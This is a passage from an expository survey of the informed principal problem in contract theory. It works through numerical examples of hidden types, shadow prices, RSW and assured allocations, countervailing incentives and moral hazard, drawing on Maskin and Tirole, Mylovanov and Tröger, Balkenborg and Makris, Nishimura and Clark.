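Both clients offer the whole schedule, and after the contractor accepts, each party reports a type. The contractor's fee averages 5 whichever cost he reports, so he has no reason to lie, and the high-cost contractor still breaks even. A steady client who claimed to be exposed would net 5 or 12.5, and an exposed client who claimed to be steady would net 25 or 2.5. The two payoffs multiply to 62.5 in each case, so the clients report honestly too.

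The exposed client has bought insurance. She pays the low-cost contractor 5 more than before so that she can pay the high-cost one 2.5 less, and the steady client takes the other side of the trade because the terms are good. The two clients are only different types that the same principal might have been, so the transfers between them go through the contractor, who is risk neutral and cares only about his average fee. In Maskin and Tirole's own model, the principal's income varies because she buys different quantities from the two types of agent, but her motive for trading is the same. If she revealed her type, the contractor's constraints would have to hold for that type alone, and she could insure nothing.

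Such differences can also arise without risk aversion. Cella studies risk-neutral principals whose types are correlated with the agent's. The ratio of shadow prices is again the probability of meeting the low-cost agent, but that probability now depends on the principal's type, so the principal's types trade with one another.

### Why the problem is hard

When the agent knows the principal's type, the modeller can solve for one type at a time, because the steady client's best contract depends only on her own payoffs and the contractor's costs. With hidden types, the modeller has to find every type's contract and the prices together. If exposed clients were three times as common as steady ones, a unit of participation slack would trade for 3.8 units of incentive slack instead of 3. The steady client would then net 19 from the low-cost contractor and about 6.8 from the high-cost one, although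 nothing about her or the contractor had changed. Her product would rise to about 129, while the exposed client's would fall to about 103, because more clients would be looking for the same insurance.

Mylovanov and Tröger describe a shortcut in which the modeller looks for amounts of slack that average to zero over the principal's types and give all the types shadow prices in the same proportions. In the client example, after trade, participation slack is worth three times as much as incentive slack to both clients, which confirms the answer. The shortcut replaces the search through each type's budget set, but the modeller still has to solve every type's problem at the same prices.

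Another difficulty is that the number of goods grows quickly with the number of types. Maskin and Tirole's assumptions, which include a single agent with two types, ensure that only two constraints are worth trading and that both have positive prices. In general, an agent with n types has n participation constraints and n(n − 1) incentive constraints, so with ten types there are a hundred goods. Mylovanov and Tröger extend the method by opening a market for every constraint and letting some prices be zero. They prove that an equilibrium exists when, among other conditions, the best outcome for the principal is always the worst for the agents, as in most markets for private goods. Continuous types would require a continuum of goods, which they describe as technically challenging.

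The same pair wrote in 2013 that even where the method works, it provides no economic intuition to help with concrete applications. They found another route for quasi-linear models with independent private values. In these models, the solution also maximises the principal's expected payoff calculated before she learns her type, subject to the constraints on both sides, so the modeller can solve a single maximisation problem without looking for prices. The 9.5 in the two-project example is such a maximum. The client example falls outside these models because the clients are risk averse.

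The agent also has a harder problem, because he has to predict what the principal will do after he accepts. In the two-project example, suppose he thinks she wants A with probability b. Type a expects a cost of 1 − b and type b expects a cost of b, so both accept a fee of 0.5 only if b is exactly one half. If b were 0.6, type b would refuse that fee and the principal would earn 9.5 half the time, or 4.75 on average. Both types would accept a fee of 0.6 for any b between 0.4 and 0.6, and she would earn 9.4. For both types to accept whatever they believe, the fee has to be 1, and she earns 9 again.

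The contractor's honesty also depends on his beliefs about the client. If he thought her steady with probability 3/4, he would expect 2.5 from reporting a low cost and 6.25 from reporting a high cost, so he would lie if his cost were low. If he thought her exposed with probability 3/4, he would expect 7.5 from a low report and 3.75 from a high report, so he would lie if his cost were high. The schedule in the table works only if he thinks the two types of client equally likely, which requires both types to offer it.

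## Checking whether concealment is worth anything

In the two-project example, the principal gained 0.5 by hiding which project she wanted. In many standard models she gains nothing by hiding her type, and the modeller can solve for each type as if the agent knew it. The tests in this section distinguish the two cases, and all of them assume private values.

### When every type values slack alike

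Consider again the firm that sells quality to a buyer, and suppose that the firm's cost is now private as well. The buyer values each unit of quality at v_H with probability p and at v_L otherwise. A firm of type t pays C(q, t) to make quality q. Two constraints bind: the low-value buyer must be willing to buy, and the high-value buyer must not prefer the product meant for the other. Let the firm fall short by r on the participation constraint and by s on the incentive constraint. The most it can then charge is

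x_L = v_L q_L + r and x_H = v_H q_H − (v_H − v_L) q_L + r + s.

The firm collects the high price with probability p, so its average profit is

V(t, r, s) = V(t, 0, 0) + r + ps.

The shadow prices are 1 and p, as for the risk-neutral principal in the previous section, and the firm's type appears only in V(t, 0, 0). Any bundle of slack with zero value at those prices therefore adds nothing to profit.

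For example, let quality q cost kq²/2, where k is 1 or 2 with equal chance, and let the buyer's value be 3 or 2 with equal chance. If the buyer knows k, the low-cost producer sells quality 3 for 8 and quality 1 for 2, and earns 2.5 as before. The high-cost producer sells quality 1.5 for 4 and quality 0.5 for 1, and earns 1.25. Now suppose the low-cost producer borrows 0.4 of participation slack from the high-cost producer and lends it 0.8 of incentive slack. The low-cost producer's prices become 7.6 and 2.4, and the high-cost producer's become 4.4 and 0.6. Their average receipts are still 5 and 2.5, so neither has gained.

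In any equilibrium, the buyer's constraints hold on average over the firm's types, so the average of r + ps over those types is at most zero, and the firm's average profit cannot exceed the average of its public-information payoffs. But each type can secure its public-information payoff, or come arbitrarily close to it, by posting its own menu with slightly lower prices, because the buyer's response to a menu doesn't depend on what he believes about the firm. Since no type can earn less than its public-information payoff, and the types together cannot earn more on average, each type earns exactly that payoff.

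Maskin and Tirole reached this conclusion in Proposition 11 of their 1990 paper, but the two-project example violates an assumption about the agent that the proposition relies on.

### A seller with a hidden cost

The same result holds when the buyer's value v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose a seller has one object that would cost her c to part with. At a price of P, she sells with probability 1 − P and earns (P − c)(1 − P) on average. The best price is (1 + c)/2, which earns her (1 − c)²/4. With a cost of 0 she charges 0.5 and earns 0.25, and with a cost of 0.5 she charges 0.75 and earns 0.0625.

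The seller's price reveals her cost, but the buyer has no use for the information. An early draft of Mylovanov and Tröger's 2013 paper gives this as the intuition for Yilankaya's result on bargaining over a single good.

Hiding the seller's cost until the buyer has paid a fee can lower her average profit. Suppose her cost is 0 or 0.5 with equal chance, and she charges 0.025 for the right to hear her price, which will be either 0.50 or 0.75. A buyer with value 0.55 expects to gain 0.05 half the time, so he is just willing to pay the fee, and buyers with lower values stay away. The high-cost seller earns about 0.074, more than the 0.0625 she gets by posting a price of 0.75. The low-cost seller earns about 0.236, less than the 0.25 she gets by posting a price of 0.50, so she would drop out of the scheme. Even if she stayed, the average profit would fall from 0.156 to 0.155.

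No other scheme earns the seller more than posting a price of (1 + c)/2. If she makes a sale to a buyer with value v slightly more likely, she collects v from him but has to leave more to every buyer with a higher value, who could pretend his value is v. With uniform values, the net gain is v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1, which economists call the virtual value and which doesn't depend on c. She does best by selling whenever 2v − 1 is at least c, and posting (1 + c)/2 does exactly that. The calculation works at every cost because the buyer with the lowest value is always the one who is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

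Mylovanov and Tröger (2008) extended the result to auctions with several bidders by adding a seller with a private cost to Myerson's 1981 auction model. Her best auction is the same whether or not the bidders know her cost. They also showed that with one buyer, every equilibrium gives her the same payoff if she can post a price. They could not prove this for several bidders, because bidders in an auction may respond to each other in more than one way, while a single buyer has only one response to a posted price, whatever he believes.

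### Comparing two optima

Their proof uses a test that applies well beyond auctions. The modeller solves two ordinary problems. The first gives the public-information optimum, which is the best contract for each type of principal when the agent knows her type. The second gives the ex ante optimum, which is the contract that maximises the principal's average payoff before she learns her type, subject to everyone's constraints at the prior belief. If some public-information optimum is also ex ante optimal, the principal gains nothing by concealing her type.

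The reason comes from Myerson's 1983 paper, which defined a strong solution as a mechanism that is both safe and undominated. A mechanism is safe if everyone would accept it and report honestly even if the agent knew the principal's type. It is undominated if no other mechanism that is feasible at the prior belief makes some types of principal better off and none worse off. Under private values, a public-information optimum is always safe, because every type of principal chooses from the same set of contracts and so none prefers another's choice. An ex ante optimum is always undominated, because a mechanism that dominated it would give the principal a higher average payoff. A contract that is optimal in both senses is therefore a strong solution, and Myerson showed that a strong solution is an equilibrium when types and outcomes are finite.

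Strong solutions also all give each type of principal the same payoff. If two of them gave some type different payoffs, the principal could build a third mechanism by giving each type whichever of the two it prefers. This mechanism would be safe and would dominate at least one of the original two, but strong solutions are undominated by definition.

Under quasi-linear payoffs and independent private values, the comparison also measures the size of any gain from secrecy. Mylovanov and Tröger's main theorem in their 2013 paper shows that the informed principal can implement her ex ante optimal contract, so the average gain is her ex ante optimal payoff minus her average public-information payoff. This is 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 in the two-project example and zero for the seller with a hidden cost. The theorem also implies that the principal loses nothing on average by waiting to write the contract until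 she knows her type, which Mylovanov and Tröger suggest may be one reason why complete long-term contracts are sometimes missing in practice. The theorem can fail when the parties cannot pay each other.

It might seem that some type of principal would always break away from a contract that is best only on average. To rule this out, the theorem relies on a condition that must hold at every belief. Let U(t) be what the contract gives type t, and let η(q) be the highest average payoff that any mechanism could give the principal if the agent held belief q. The condition is

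η(q) ≤ Σ q(t) U(t) for every belief q.

In the two-project example, if the agent thinks the principal wants A with probability b, the more inconvenienced type of agent must be paid the larger of b and 1 − b, and η is 10 minus that payment. The public-information payoffs of 9 and 9 fail at every b strictly between 0 and 1. The option contract with a fee of 0.5 passes because its average is 9.5 at every belief and η never exceeds 9.5. The contract that charges the principal nothing for A and 1 for B also passes, with an average of 9 + b.

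The difficult half of the proof is showing that the condition is necessary. If it fails at some belief, moving money between the principal's types can make each of them prefer a new contract, but some type may then want to pose as another. The proof gives that type an average of her own terms and the other type's terms, and adds the other type's probability to hers. The agent faces the same average as before, and the belief now includes one fewer type. Repeating this step eventually produces a contract that the remaining types prefer and under which nobody wants to lie, so the original contract was vulnerable.

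### When different principals fear different agents

Proposition 11 and the two-project example both have quasi-linear payoffs, private values, one agent and two independent types on each side, yet concealment is worth nothing in Proposition 11 and 0.5 in the two-project example. The results differ because Maskin and Tirole assume that one type of agent is better off than the other at every outcome, an assumption that Fleckinger (2007) singles out in *Informed Principal and Countervailing Incentives*. In the shadow-price derivation, this assumption implies that the low-value buyer is the one who might refuse, whatever the firm's cost. In the two-project example, each type of agent has a project that suits him better, so which type might refuse depends on what the principal wants.

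An agent has countervailing incentives when he would sometimes like to exaggerate his cost and sometimes to understate it. In Fleckinger's model, an agent with a higher fixed cost has a lower marginal cost. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose a supplier is either a factory, with a set-up cost of 22.5 and a cost of 3 per unit, or a workshop, with no set-up cost and a cost of 6 per unit. The workshop is cheaper below 7.5 units and the factory is cheaper above. A small customer values y units at 10y − y²/2, and a large customer values them three times as much. All types are equally likely.

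If the customer could see the supplier's type, she would order the efficient quantity and pay exactly what it cost.

| Customer | Order from a factory | Order from a workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7 units for 43.5 | 4 units for 24 |
| Large | 9 units for 49.5 | 8 units for 48 |

Suppose she offers this schedule when the supplier's type is private. An honest supplier breaks even, and he would gain the following amounts by lying.

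| Lie | Small customer | Large customer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory poses as workshop | −10.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Workshop poses as factory | 1.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 |

A supplier who knows which customer he faces can sometimes profit by lying about his costs, so neither type of customer could use the schedule openly. He can't profit by lying if he thinks the two types are equally likely, so both get the whole gain from trade, an average of 5 for the small customer and 97.5 for the large one, even though they can't see his costs.

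Fleckinger proves that this happens exactly when the quantity at which the two technologies cost the same lies between the average order meant for the workshop and the average order meant for the factory. Here the averages are 6 and 8 and the costs are equal at 7.5, so the condition holds. But the result depends on the probabilities. If nine customers in ten were small, the average order meant for the factory would be 7.2, below 7.5, and a workshop would gain by posing as a factory.

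The gain from concealment can be small. If the supplier knew the customer's type, the small customer would order 7.5 units from the factory instead of 7, and the large customer would order 7.5 from the workshop instead of 8. Both technologies cost 45 at that quantity, so neither customer has a reason to lie. The small customer's payoff falls to about 4.94 and the large customer's to about 97.31, so concealment is worth 0.06 to the small customer and 0.19 to the large one.

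Mylovanov and Tröger's 2013 paper gives a simple way to check the assumption in models where payoffs are linear in types. The assumption holds if, for every outcome, the agent's payoff relative to refusing moves in the same direction as his type. The same type of agent is then on the verge of refusing whichever principal he faces, so the principal gains nothing from concealment. The seller with a hidden cost passes this check, because a buyer who values the object more gains more from any chance of getting it.

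Changing what happens after a refusal can reverse the answer. Suppose the principal and the agent each own half of a company, and each values the whole at an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent's deal gets worse as his value rises if he expects to sell his half, and better if he expects to buy hers. When he knows that her value is t, she does best to offer to buy his half at t/2 or sell him hers at (1 + t)/2, where both prices are for the whole company. She then earns (t² + (1 − t)²)/8 on average, and they fail to trade half the time.

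When her value is private, the 2013 paper shows that the best contract has three stages, which come out as follows with these numbers.

1. The agent pays 0.25 and becomes the owner of the whole company.
2. The principal may buy the whole company from him for 0.5, and does so if her value is above 0.5.
3. She makes a final offer. If he still owns the company, she offers to buy it for t/2. If she has bought it, she offers to sell it back for (1 + t)/2.

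An agent with value 0.25 loses 0.125 if he is left with the company and gains 0.125 if the principal buys it, so he breaks even on average. An agent with value 0.75 gains 0.125 in the first case and loses 0.125 in the second, so he also breaks even. A principal with value 0 or 1 earns 0.25, twice her public-information payoff. Only a principal with value 0.5 gains nothing, and the principal's average payoff rises from 0.083 to 0.146. If she had owned the whole company at the start, she would have posted a price and gained nothing from secrecy.

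### Gains when the agent's types are ordered

Concealment can be valuable even when the agent's types are ranked in the same way at every outcome. In an example from Mylovanov and Tröger's 2008 paper, the agent's type is uniform between 0 and 1, and higher types find extra work more burdensome. The principal's cost parameter is 9 or 49. The agent will report honestly only if the amount of work never rises with his reported type. The profit-maximising schedule falls throughout for the principal with parameter 49, but for the principal with parameter 9 it rises slightly up to type 1/6 and then falls.

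If the agent knows that the principal's parameter is 9, she has to flatten the schedule by giving the same terms to a range of types, which economists call bunching. If he doesn't know, only the average of the two schedules has to fall. A probability of parameter 9 below about 0.8 per cent is enough for this, and she then earns more than she would if the agent knew her parameter.

The example meets all of Proposition 11's assumptions except that the agent has more than two types. It shows that dropping the restriction to two types, which Maskin and Tirole had written was not essential, requires further conditions on the curvature of the agent's payoff. In the 2008 paper, such conditions and a standard one on the distribution of types are enough to restore irrelevance for a monopolist with private costs who sells several products.

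A shortage of cash has a similar effect. Suppose a seller has either one or three units of a good, with equal chance, and doesn't value them herself. A buyer values each unit at 1 but has only 2 to spend. If he knows her stock, she sells one unit for 1, which is all it is worth to him, or three units for 2, which is all he has, and she earns 1.5 on average. If he doesn't know it, she can sell him everything she has for 2. He is willing to pay this because he expects two units, and she gets 2 whatever her stock. Secrecy helps her because the buyer's gain of 1 when she has three units offsets his loss of 1 when she has one.

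### When the two parties' types are related

All these tests assume that the principal's type is independent of the agent's. When the types are correlated, a privately informed principal typically does strictly better than one whose information is public, because the parties can bet on the principal's type.

Suppose a job costs the agent 1 or 5, and the principal's type is X or Y. A high-cost agent thinks X has probability 3/4, and a low-cost agent thinks it has probability 1/4. The principal pays an agent who reports a high cost 5 for the job, then adds 2 if she is type X or subtracts 6 if she is type Y. A high-cost agent expects to break even on this bet. A low-cost agent who claimed a high cost would gain 4 on the job but expect to lose 4 on the bet, so he gains nothing by lying, and the principal no longer has to pay him extra to report his cost truthfully.

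But the principal herself reports whether she is X or Y, and once an agent has reported a high cost, she saves 8 by reporting Y. Her own incentive constraints therefore limit the bets she can offer. This is why Cella's principal, who faces a single agent, captures more of the surplus but not all of it.

With more participants, the principal can capture the whole surplus. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, study mechanisms in which the payments among the parties sum to zero, so no outsider covers the bets. They need two conditions. The first, from Crémer and McLean, is that no type's beliefs about the other parties are a mixture of the beliefs of that party's other types. A bet can then be fair to one type and unfavorable to the rest. The second, which they call identifiability, is that for any distorted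 pattern of reports, at least one party could not have caused it by lying alone. That party can receive the fines without being tempted to lie to trigger them. Both conditions hold for almost all probability distributions when there are at least three parties, counting the principal, and no party has more types than the others have combinations of types.

An informed principal can then carry out the efficient decision and keep the entire expected surplus. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025), a paper on auctions that use machine-learning predictions, attributes a similar result under similar conditions to Severinov's 2008 article. The paper rules out such contracts in its own auction setting, where the seller discloses her signals because buyers would not find the alternatives credible.

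Independence also matters when the principal can choose how much to learn. In *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Principal Learning*, Clark and Li study a principal who cannot commit to how she will use what she learns. With independent private values and quasi-linear payoffs, she learns everything in some optimal mechanism. With correlated types, or when the parties' values depend on each other's information, full learning can be strictly worse for her.

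## Solving the case where the principal's information matters to the agent

So far the agent has cared about the principal's type only because it affected what she would do inside the mechanism. Under common values, her type also affects what the deal is worth to the agent, as the worker's productivity did for the employer who did not know it.

Mylovanov and Tröger study such a case in *Neo-Optimum*, using a version of Spence's 1973 job market model. The principal is a worker whose productivity θ is 1 or 2, and the agent is an employer who believes it is 2 with probability b. A contract specifies a task level e and a wage w between 0 and 2. The worker earns w − e/θ, and the employer earns θ − w, or nothing if he does not hire her. The task produces nothing for the employer, but it costs the low type twice as much as the high type.

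If the employer knew the worker's productivity, each type would ask for a wage equal to her productivity and do no task, so the low type would earn 1 and the high type 2. Public-information contracts are always safe under private values, but they aren't here, because the low type would also ask for 2, and an employer who thought either type might be asking would refuse.

### The contract that works under any belief

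Suppose the worker wants a contract that the employer will accept whatever he believes about her type. The employer must not lose money on either type, so the wage can be at most 1 for the low type and 2 for the high type. Neither type may prefer the other's terms. The low type does best with a wage of 1 and no task. The high type can have a wage of 2 if her task e is large enough that the low type would not gain by copying her. Copying would earn the low type 2 − e, so the smallest such task is e = 1.

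| Type | Wage | Task | Payoff | Payoff if the employer knew her type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The high type gains nothing from a smaller task at a lower wage. To keep the low type away, she would have to give up 0.1 in wages for every 0.1 she took off the task, but the lighter task would save her only 0.05.

These terms are called the RSW allocation, after Rothschild, Stiglitz and Wilson, who studied insurance markets in the 1970s. Among the allocations the agent would accept whatever he believes about the principal, it is the best for every principal type. One allocation can be best for every type because, as with strong solutions, the principal can combine two acceptable allocations by letting each type choose between them.

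Each type of worker can secure nearly her RSW payoff, whatever the employer believes about her type. Suppose she offers a contract that lets her choose, once hired, between a wage of 0.99 with no task and a wage of 1.98 with a task of 1. The low type's payoff is 0.99 from the first option and 0.98 from the second, so she takes the first. The high type's payoff is 0.99 from the first and 1.48 from the second, so she takes the second. The employer gains 0.01 from the low type and 0.02 from the high type, so he signs either way. The worker can make these gains as small as she likes, so no equilibrium can give the low type a payoff below 1 or the high type a payoff below 1.5.

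The guarantee depends on the principal choosing an option after the employer has signed. If the high type proposed only the task of 1 for 1.98, an employer who believed she was a low type would expect to lose 0.98 and refuse. He can accept the option contract because a low type would choose the other option. A rule against option contracts would therefore remove the guarantee.

### When the high type prefers to pool

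The high type has to do a task that is useful to nobody to get her guaranteed payoff of 1.5. If the employer keeps his prior belief, both types can instead ask for a wage of 1 + b and do no task. The employer loses b on a low type and gains 1 − b on a high type, so he breaks even on average. The low type is always better off this way, and the high type is better off when b exceeds one half.

When b is 3/4, the high type accepts a wage 0.25 below her productivity and avoids a task that would have cost her 0.5. She is trading slack, as the two types of principal did in the two-project example, but here the wage she gives up goes to the low type so that the low type no longer wants to copy her.

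Intermediate contracts are also possible. With b again at 3/4, the worker could choose between no task for 1.3 and a task of 0.6 for 1.9. The low type earns 1.3 from either option, and the high type earns 1.6 from the second. The employer loses 0.3 each on a quarter of workers and gains 0.1 each on the rest.

### Reading off the equilibria

Maskin and Tirole showed in 1992 how to find all the equilibrium outcomes of such a game. The procedure has three steps.

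1. Find the RSW allocation. In models like this one, start with the lowest type, who gets her public-information contract, and work upwards, giving each type the best terms that the type below her does not envy.
2. Check whether any allocation that is feasible at the prior belief makes some type better off and none worse off.
3. If there is none, the RSW payoffs are the only equilibrium payoffs. Otherwise, the equilibria are all the feasible allocations that weakly dominate the RSW allocation, meaning that they give every type at least as much.

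For step 2 in the job-market example, let u_L and u_H be the payoffs of the two types. The cheapest way to deliver them is to pay the low type u_L for no task and to give the high type a task of 2(u_H − u_L) and a wage of 2u_H − u_L. The low type would then earn exactly u_L by copying. The employer accepts if

2b·u_H + (1 − 2b)·u_L ≤ 1 + b.

The RSW payoffs of 1 and 1.5 satisfy this with equality at every b. If b is below one half, both payoffs have positive weights, so neither type can gain unless the other loses. If b is above one half, the weight on u_L is negative, and raising the low type's payoff makes it possible to raise the high type's too.

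| Chance of the high type | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | Low 1, high 1.5 |
| 1/2 | Low anything from 1 to 1.5, high 1.5 |
| 3/4 | All points in the triangle with corners (1, 1.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (1.75, 1.75) |

In the last row, the RSW allocation is still an equilibrium, although both types would earn more from a flat wage of 1.75. If the employer takes a request for the flat wage as a sign that the worker is a low type, he refuses, so she is better off not asking. Mylovanov and Tröger's neo-optimum excludes the RSW allocation here and selects the flat wage.

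### What deters a deviation

Payoffs above the RSW level must still pass the earlier test against each alternative contract. An obvious belief to try as a deterrent is that anyone who proposes an unexpected contract is a low type. In the job-market example, this always works because wages cannot exceed 2. An employer who is sure that he faces a low type will not let her earn more than 1, so the high type's terms, which the low type could also choose, must satisfy w − e ≤ 1. The high type's payoff, w − e/2, is halfway between w and w − e, so it is at most 1.5.

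Without the cap on wages, that belief can fail to deter the worker. Suppose she proposes a contract that lets her choose between no task for 0.99 and a task of 9 for 9.98. A low type prefers the first option by 0.01, so an employer who is certain that she is a low type expects a small profit and signs. A high type then takes the second option and earns 5.48. But if the employer believes the chance that she is a high type is more than about 1 in 800, he expects to lose money and refuses.

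The belief that deters a deviation therefore varies from contract to contract. Nishimura shows how to find a deterring belief when the RSW allocation is undominated at some belief, which need not be the prior. In the job-market example, any b between 0 and 1/2 meets this condition. The proof reuses the small game between a sure payoff and a rival contract, but draws the types from the belief at which the RSW allocation is undominated instead of the prior. Because the allocation is undominated there, the agent's belief in the small game deters every type who earns at least her RSW payoff. The prior affects only which allocations the agent will accept in equilibrium.

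Later authors have corrected the condition in Maskin and Tirole's theorem, which required the RSW allocation to be interim efficient (a form of Pareto efficiency given what each party knows) at some belief that gives every type a positive probability. According to Nishimura, Dosis found cases in which this is not enough and replaced it with a stronger condition called interim optimality. Nishimura's own condition, that the RSW allocation be undominated, is also stronger. *On the informed principal model with common values* (Dosis, 2022) also examines when a modeller can restrict attention to direct mechanisms without loss of generality, and gives guidelines for applications such as insurance, procurement and security design.

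An earlier version of *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values* shows that the difficulty comes from mechanisms in which the agent also makes announcements. If the principal may offer only mechanisms in which she alone makes announcements, Maskin and Tirole's conclusion holds even if the RSW allocation is not interim efficient at any belief that leaves doubt about her type.

The restriction helps because the agent can only accept or refuse such a contract. If he would lose money on the option that some type would choose, he refuses when he believes that he faces that type, so no type gains by proposing the contract. If he would lose money on no type, he accepts under any belief, but no such contract is better for any type than the RSW allocation. The contract with a wage of 9.98 belongs to the first case. The worker does not propose it because the employer would believe that she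 is highly productive and refuse.

An agent who can send messages can do more than refuse, and whatever he believes about the principal's type, his best response might suit one of the types. The warehouse owner's guard had responses other than refusing when he could decide which shift paid 61.

### The assured allocation

The RSW allocation depends on which types are possible but not on how likely they are. If b is 0.999, the high type still does a task of 1 to prove its type to an employer who is already almost sure of it, and at b = 1 the task drops to 0. *An Undominated Mechanism for a Class of Informed Principal Problems* (Balkenborg and Makris, 2015) proposes an alternative, the assured allocation, which changes gradually with the probabilities.

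Their principal is a seller who chooses how many units to produce. A more productive type has lower costs and makes a product that is worth at least as much to the buyer. The modeller adds the types one at a time, starting with the least productive:

1. If the lowest type were the only one, she would keep the whole gain from trade. This is her assured claim.
2. With only the two lowest types present, find the contract that pays the second type most, provided that the first type gets at least her claim and does not envy the second, and that the buyer breaks even on average. The second type's payoff is her claim.
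3. Add the third type in the same way, protecting the claims of the first two, and continue to the top.

Each type therefore earns at least what she could have had if nobody more productive existed.

For example, suppose a seller makes either an ordinary product, worth 6 a unit to the buyer, or a fine product, worth 7 a unit. Making q units costs 2q + q²/2 if the product is ordinary and q + q²/2 if it is fine. If the buyer knew which product it was, the ordinary seller would sell 4 units for 24 and earn 8, and the fine seller would sell 6 units for 42 and earn 18. But the ordinary seller could earn 12 by copying the fine one. In the RSW allocation, the fine seller raises her output to 8 units and earns 16. The ordinary seller would then earn 8 by copying her, the same as on her own terms, so she is willing to keep them.

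The assured allocation keeps the ordinary seller's output at 4 units and makes the fine seller's output larger when ordinary sellers are more common.

| Chance of a fine product | Fine seller's output | Ordinary seller earns | Fine seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 9.25 | 16.25 |
| 2/3 | 6.5 | 10.25 | 16.75 |
| Close to 1 | Close to 6 | Close to 12 | Close to 18 |

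In the first row, the assured and RSW allocations are the same. In the second row, the fine seller charges 47.75 for 7 units worth 49, and the ordinary seller charges 25.25 for 4 units worth 24. The buyer therefore gains 1.25 when the seller is fine and loses 1.25 when the seller is ordinary. This transfer to the ordinary seller lets the fine seller produce 7 units instead of the 8 in the RSW allocation, which is closer to the efficient 6.

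Balkenborg and Makris prove that the assured allocation exists, is unique, and is always an equilibrium of the game between principal and agent. It weakly dominates the RSW allocation and coincides with it when the RSW allocation is undominated. No mechanism without lotteries dominates the assured allocation.

With three or more types of principal, a mechanism with lotteries sometimes improves on one without them. In Balkenborg and Makris's example, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 from the lowest type to the highest. The middle type's output would be 3.05 to discourage the lowest type from imitating her, and the top type's would be only 2.57 because the types below her are rare. The top type would then prefer the middle type's terms, so without a lottery the two must share an output of about 2.6. If the middle type's output is random, her terms can become less attractive to the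 top type, and the two can have different terms again. The right lottery also increases the gain from trade, which leaves more for every type.

Balkenborg and Makris also compare the two allocations in a market where several uninformed buyers post contracts and can withdraw them after seeing what others have posted, before the informed seller picks one. If high types are common, the RSW allocation cannot survive, because a buyer could profit by offering a pooling contract that attracts every type. The assured allocation can survive for some type probabilities, including all those for which the buyers profit only from the highest type. Their model does not cover insurance, where a customer who wants to pass for a better risk has to copy someone who buys less cover.

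### When the agent has information as well

In all these models, only the principal has private information. Nishimura studies a seller and a buyer who both have private information. The seller's good is either ordinary or fine, and keeping it is worth 0 or 100 to the seller, respectively. A cool buyer values an ordinary good at 400 and a fine one at 700, and a keen buyer values them at 500 and 800. All types are equally likely.

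If the buyer could see the quality, the seller would charge 400 for an ordinary good and 700 for a fine one, and everyone would buy. But since the buyer can't see it, a seller with an ordinary good would charge 700 too. In the RSW allocation, the ordinary good sells to everyone at 400, and the fine good sells only to keen buyers at 800. A seller with an ordinary good gains nothing by charging 800, because she would sell half as often and still earn 400. A seller with a fine good earns 350. She signals quality by selling less often, so a trade worth 600 fails to happen a quarter of the time.

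A flat price of 550 would earn them 550 and 450. At that price, a cool buyer breaks even on average and a keen buyer gains, so both accept. The RSW allocation is therefore dominated, and the game has infinitely many equilibria.

The two types of seller can gain an amount that depends on p, the probability of a fine good. If a seller of a fine good sells to cool buyers with a small probability x, her revenue rises by 350x, because half of all buyers are cool and pay 700. She must also leave 50x to keen buyers, who could pretend to be cool. The net revenue is 300x, but both types of seller must share it, because otherwise the ordinary seller would copy the fine one. Each therefore receives 300px on average. The fine seller is also giving up a good worth 100 to her with an added probability of x/2, so she loses 50x. She gains only if 300px exceeds 50x, which requires p to exceed 1/6. At lower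 values of p, the RSW allocation is undominated and its payoffs are the only equilibrium payoffs.

Nishimura describes the RSW allocation for any number of types, assuming that each party's valuation is the sum of a part that depends on the seller's type and a part that depends on the buyer's. Trade occurs when the buyer's virtual value exceeds the seller's virtual cost, which is the good's worth to the seller plus an amount that discourages the next-lower seller type from copying her. Both parties' private information reduces trade, since the seller holds back sales to limit the buyer's surplus and to prove her quality.

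The guarantee is harder to establish here, because an agent with information of his own can do more than accept or refuse. Suppose the seller offers the RSW allocation as a direct mechanism, and both parties always report their lower type. The good then sells for 400. A seller with a fine good would not gain by reporting its quality truthfully, because a buyer who claims to be cool cannot buy a fine good. The buyer has no reason to change his report, because he pays 400 either way. This is an equilibrium whatever the buyer believes, and it gives the seller of a fine good 300 instead of 350. Nishimura restores the guarantee with a more elaborate mechanism, adapted from work by Abreu and Matsushima, that removes the unwanted equilibrium and yields payoffs arbitrarily close to RSW.

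### When the agent chooses how hard to work

The guarantee can fail altogether under moral hazard, when the agent takes an action that the contract cannot control. In an example from *The Informed Principal with Agent Moral Hazard* (Clark, 2021), a firm knows whether a task has quality θ = 2 or θ = 4, but an employee does not. His effort e costs him e²/2 and yields a profit of θe. The firm offers him a share of the profit, along with a payment that may go in either direction.

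If the firm could choose the employee's effort, it would pay him his cost and keep the profit. The task's quality θ would not matter to him, and the two types of firm would earn 2 and 8 in every equilibrium. When the employee chooses his own effort, he needs to know θ to decide how hard to work for a share of the profit. If he knew it, the firm would sell him the whole profit for a fee of 2 or 8 and again earn the full surplus. But the weaker firm would charge 8 if he believed it was the stronger one.

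The counterpart of the RSW allocation is the best outcome for each type of firm that remains acceptable to an employee who knows the task's quality. The firm with the weaker task sells the employee the whole profit for 2. The firm with the better task gives him half the profit and charges no fee, so he works 2 units and the firm earns 4. If the weaker firm copied this contract, it would earn 2 × ½ × 2 = 2, the same as it gets by selling, so it has no reason to copy. The employee gains 2 from the better firm, which cannot charge him for this gain because a fee would attract the weaker firm.

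Suppose the firm offers these two arrangements as an option contract. The employee signs but may take the choice of a half share as a sign of a poor task and work 1 unit instead of 2. The better firm then earns 2 from the half share, the same as from the fee, and the weaker firm earns 1, so both might as well charge the fee. Neither chooses the half share, so nothing contradicts the employee's belief, and the better firm earns 2 instead of 4. Under common values without moral hazard, the agent's belief could do no harm after he accepted, but here it also affects how hard he works.

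As Clark points out, some equilibria therefore pay less than this benchmark. Suppose the task is poor with probability 3/4. Both types of firm can sell the employee the whole profit for 3.5, the average surplus, and reveal the quality after the employee has signed. The better firm then earns 3.5 rather than 4, but it cannot earn more than 3 by deviating if the employee takes any other offer as a sign of a poor task. When the probability of a poor task exceeds 47/54, or about 0.87, it is no longer an equilibrium for both types to charge the average surplus.

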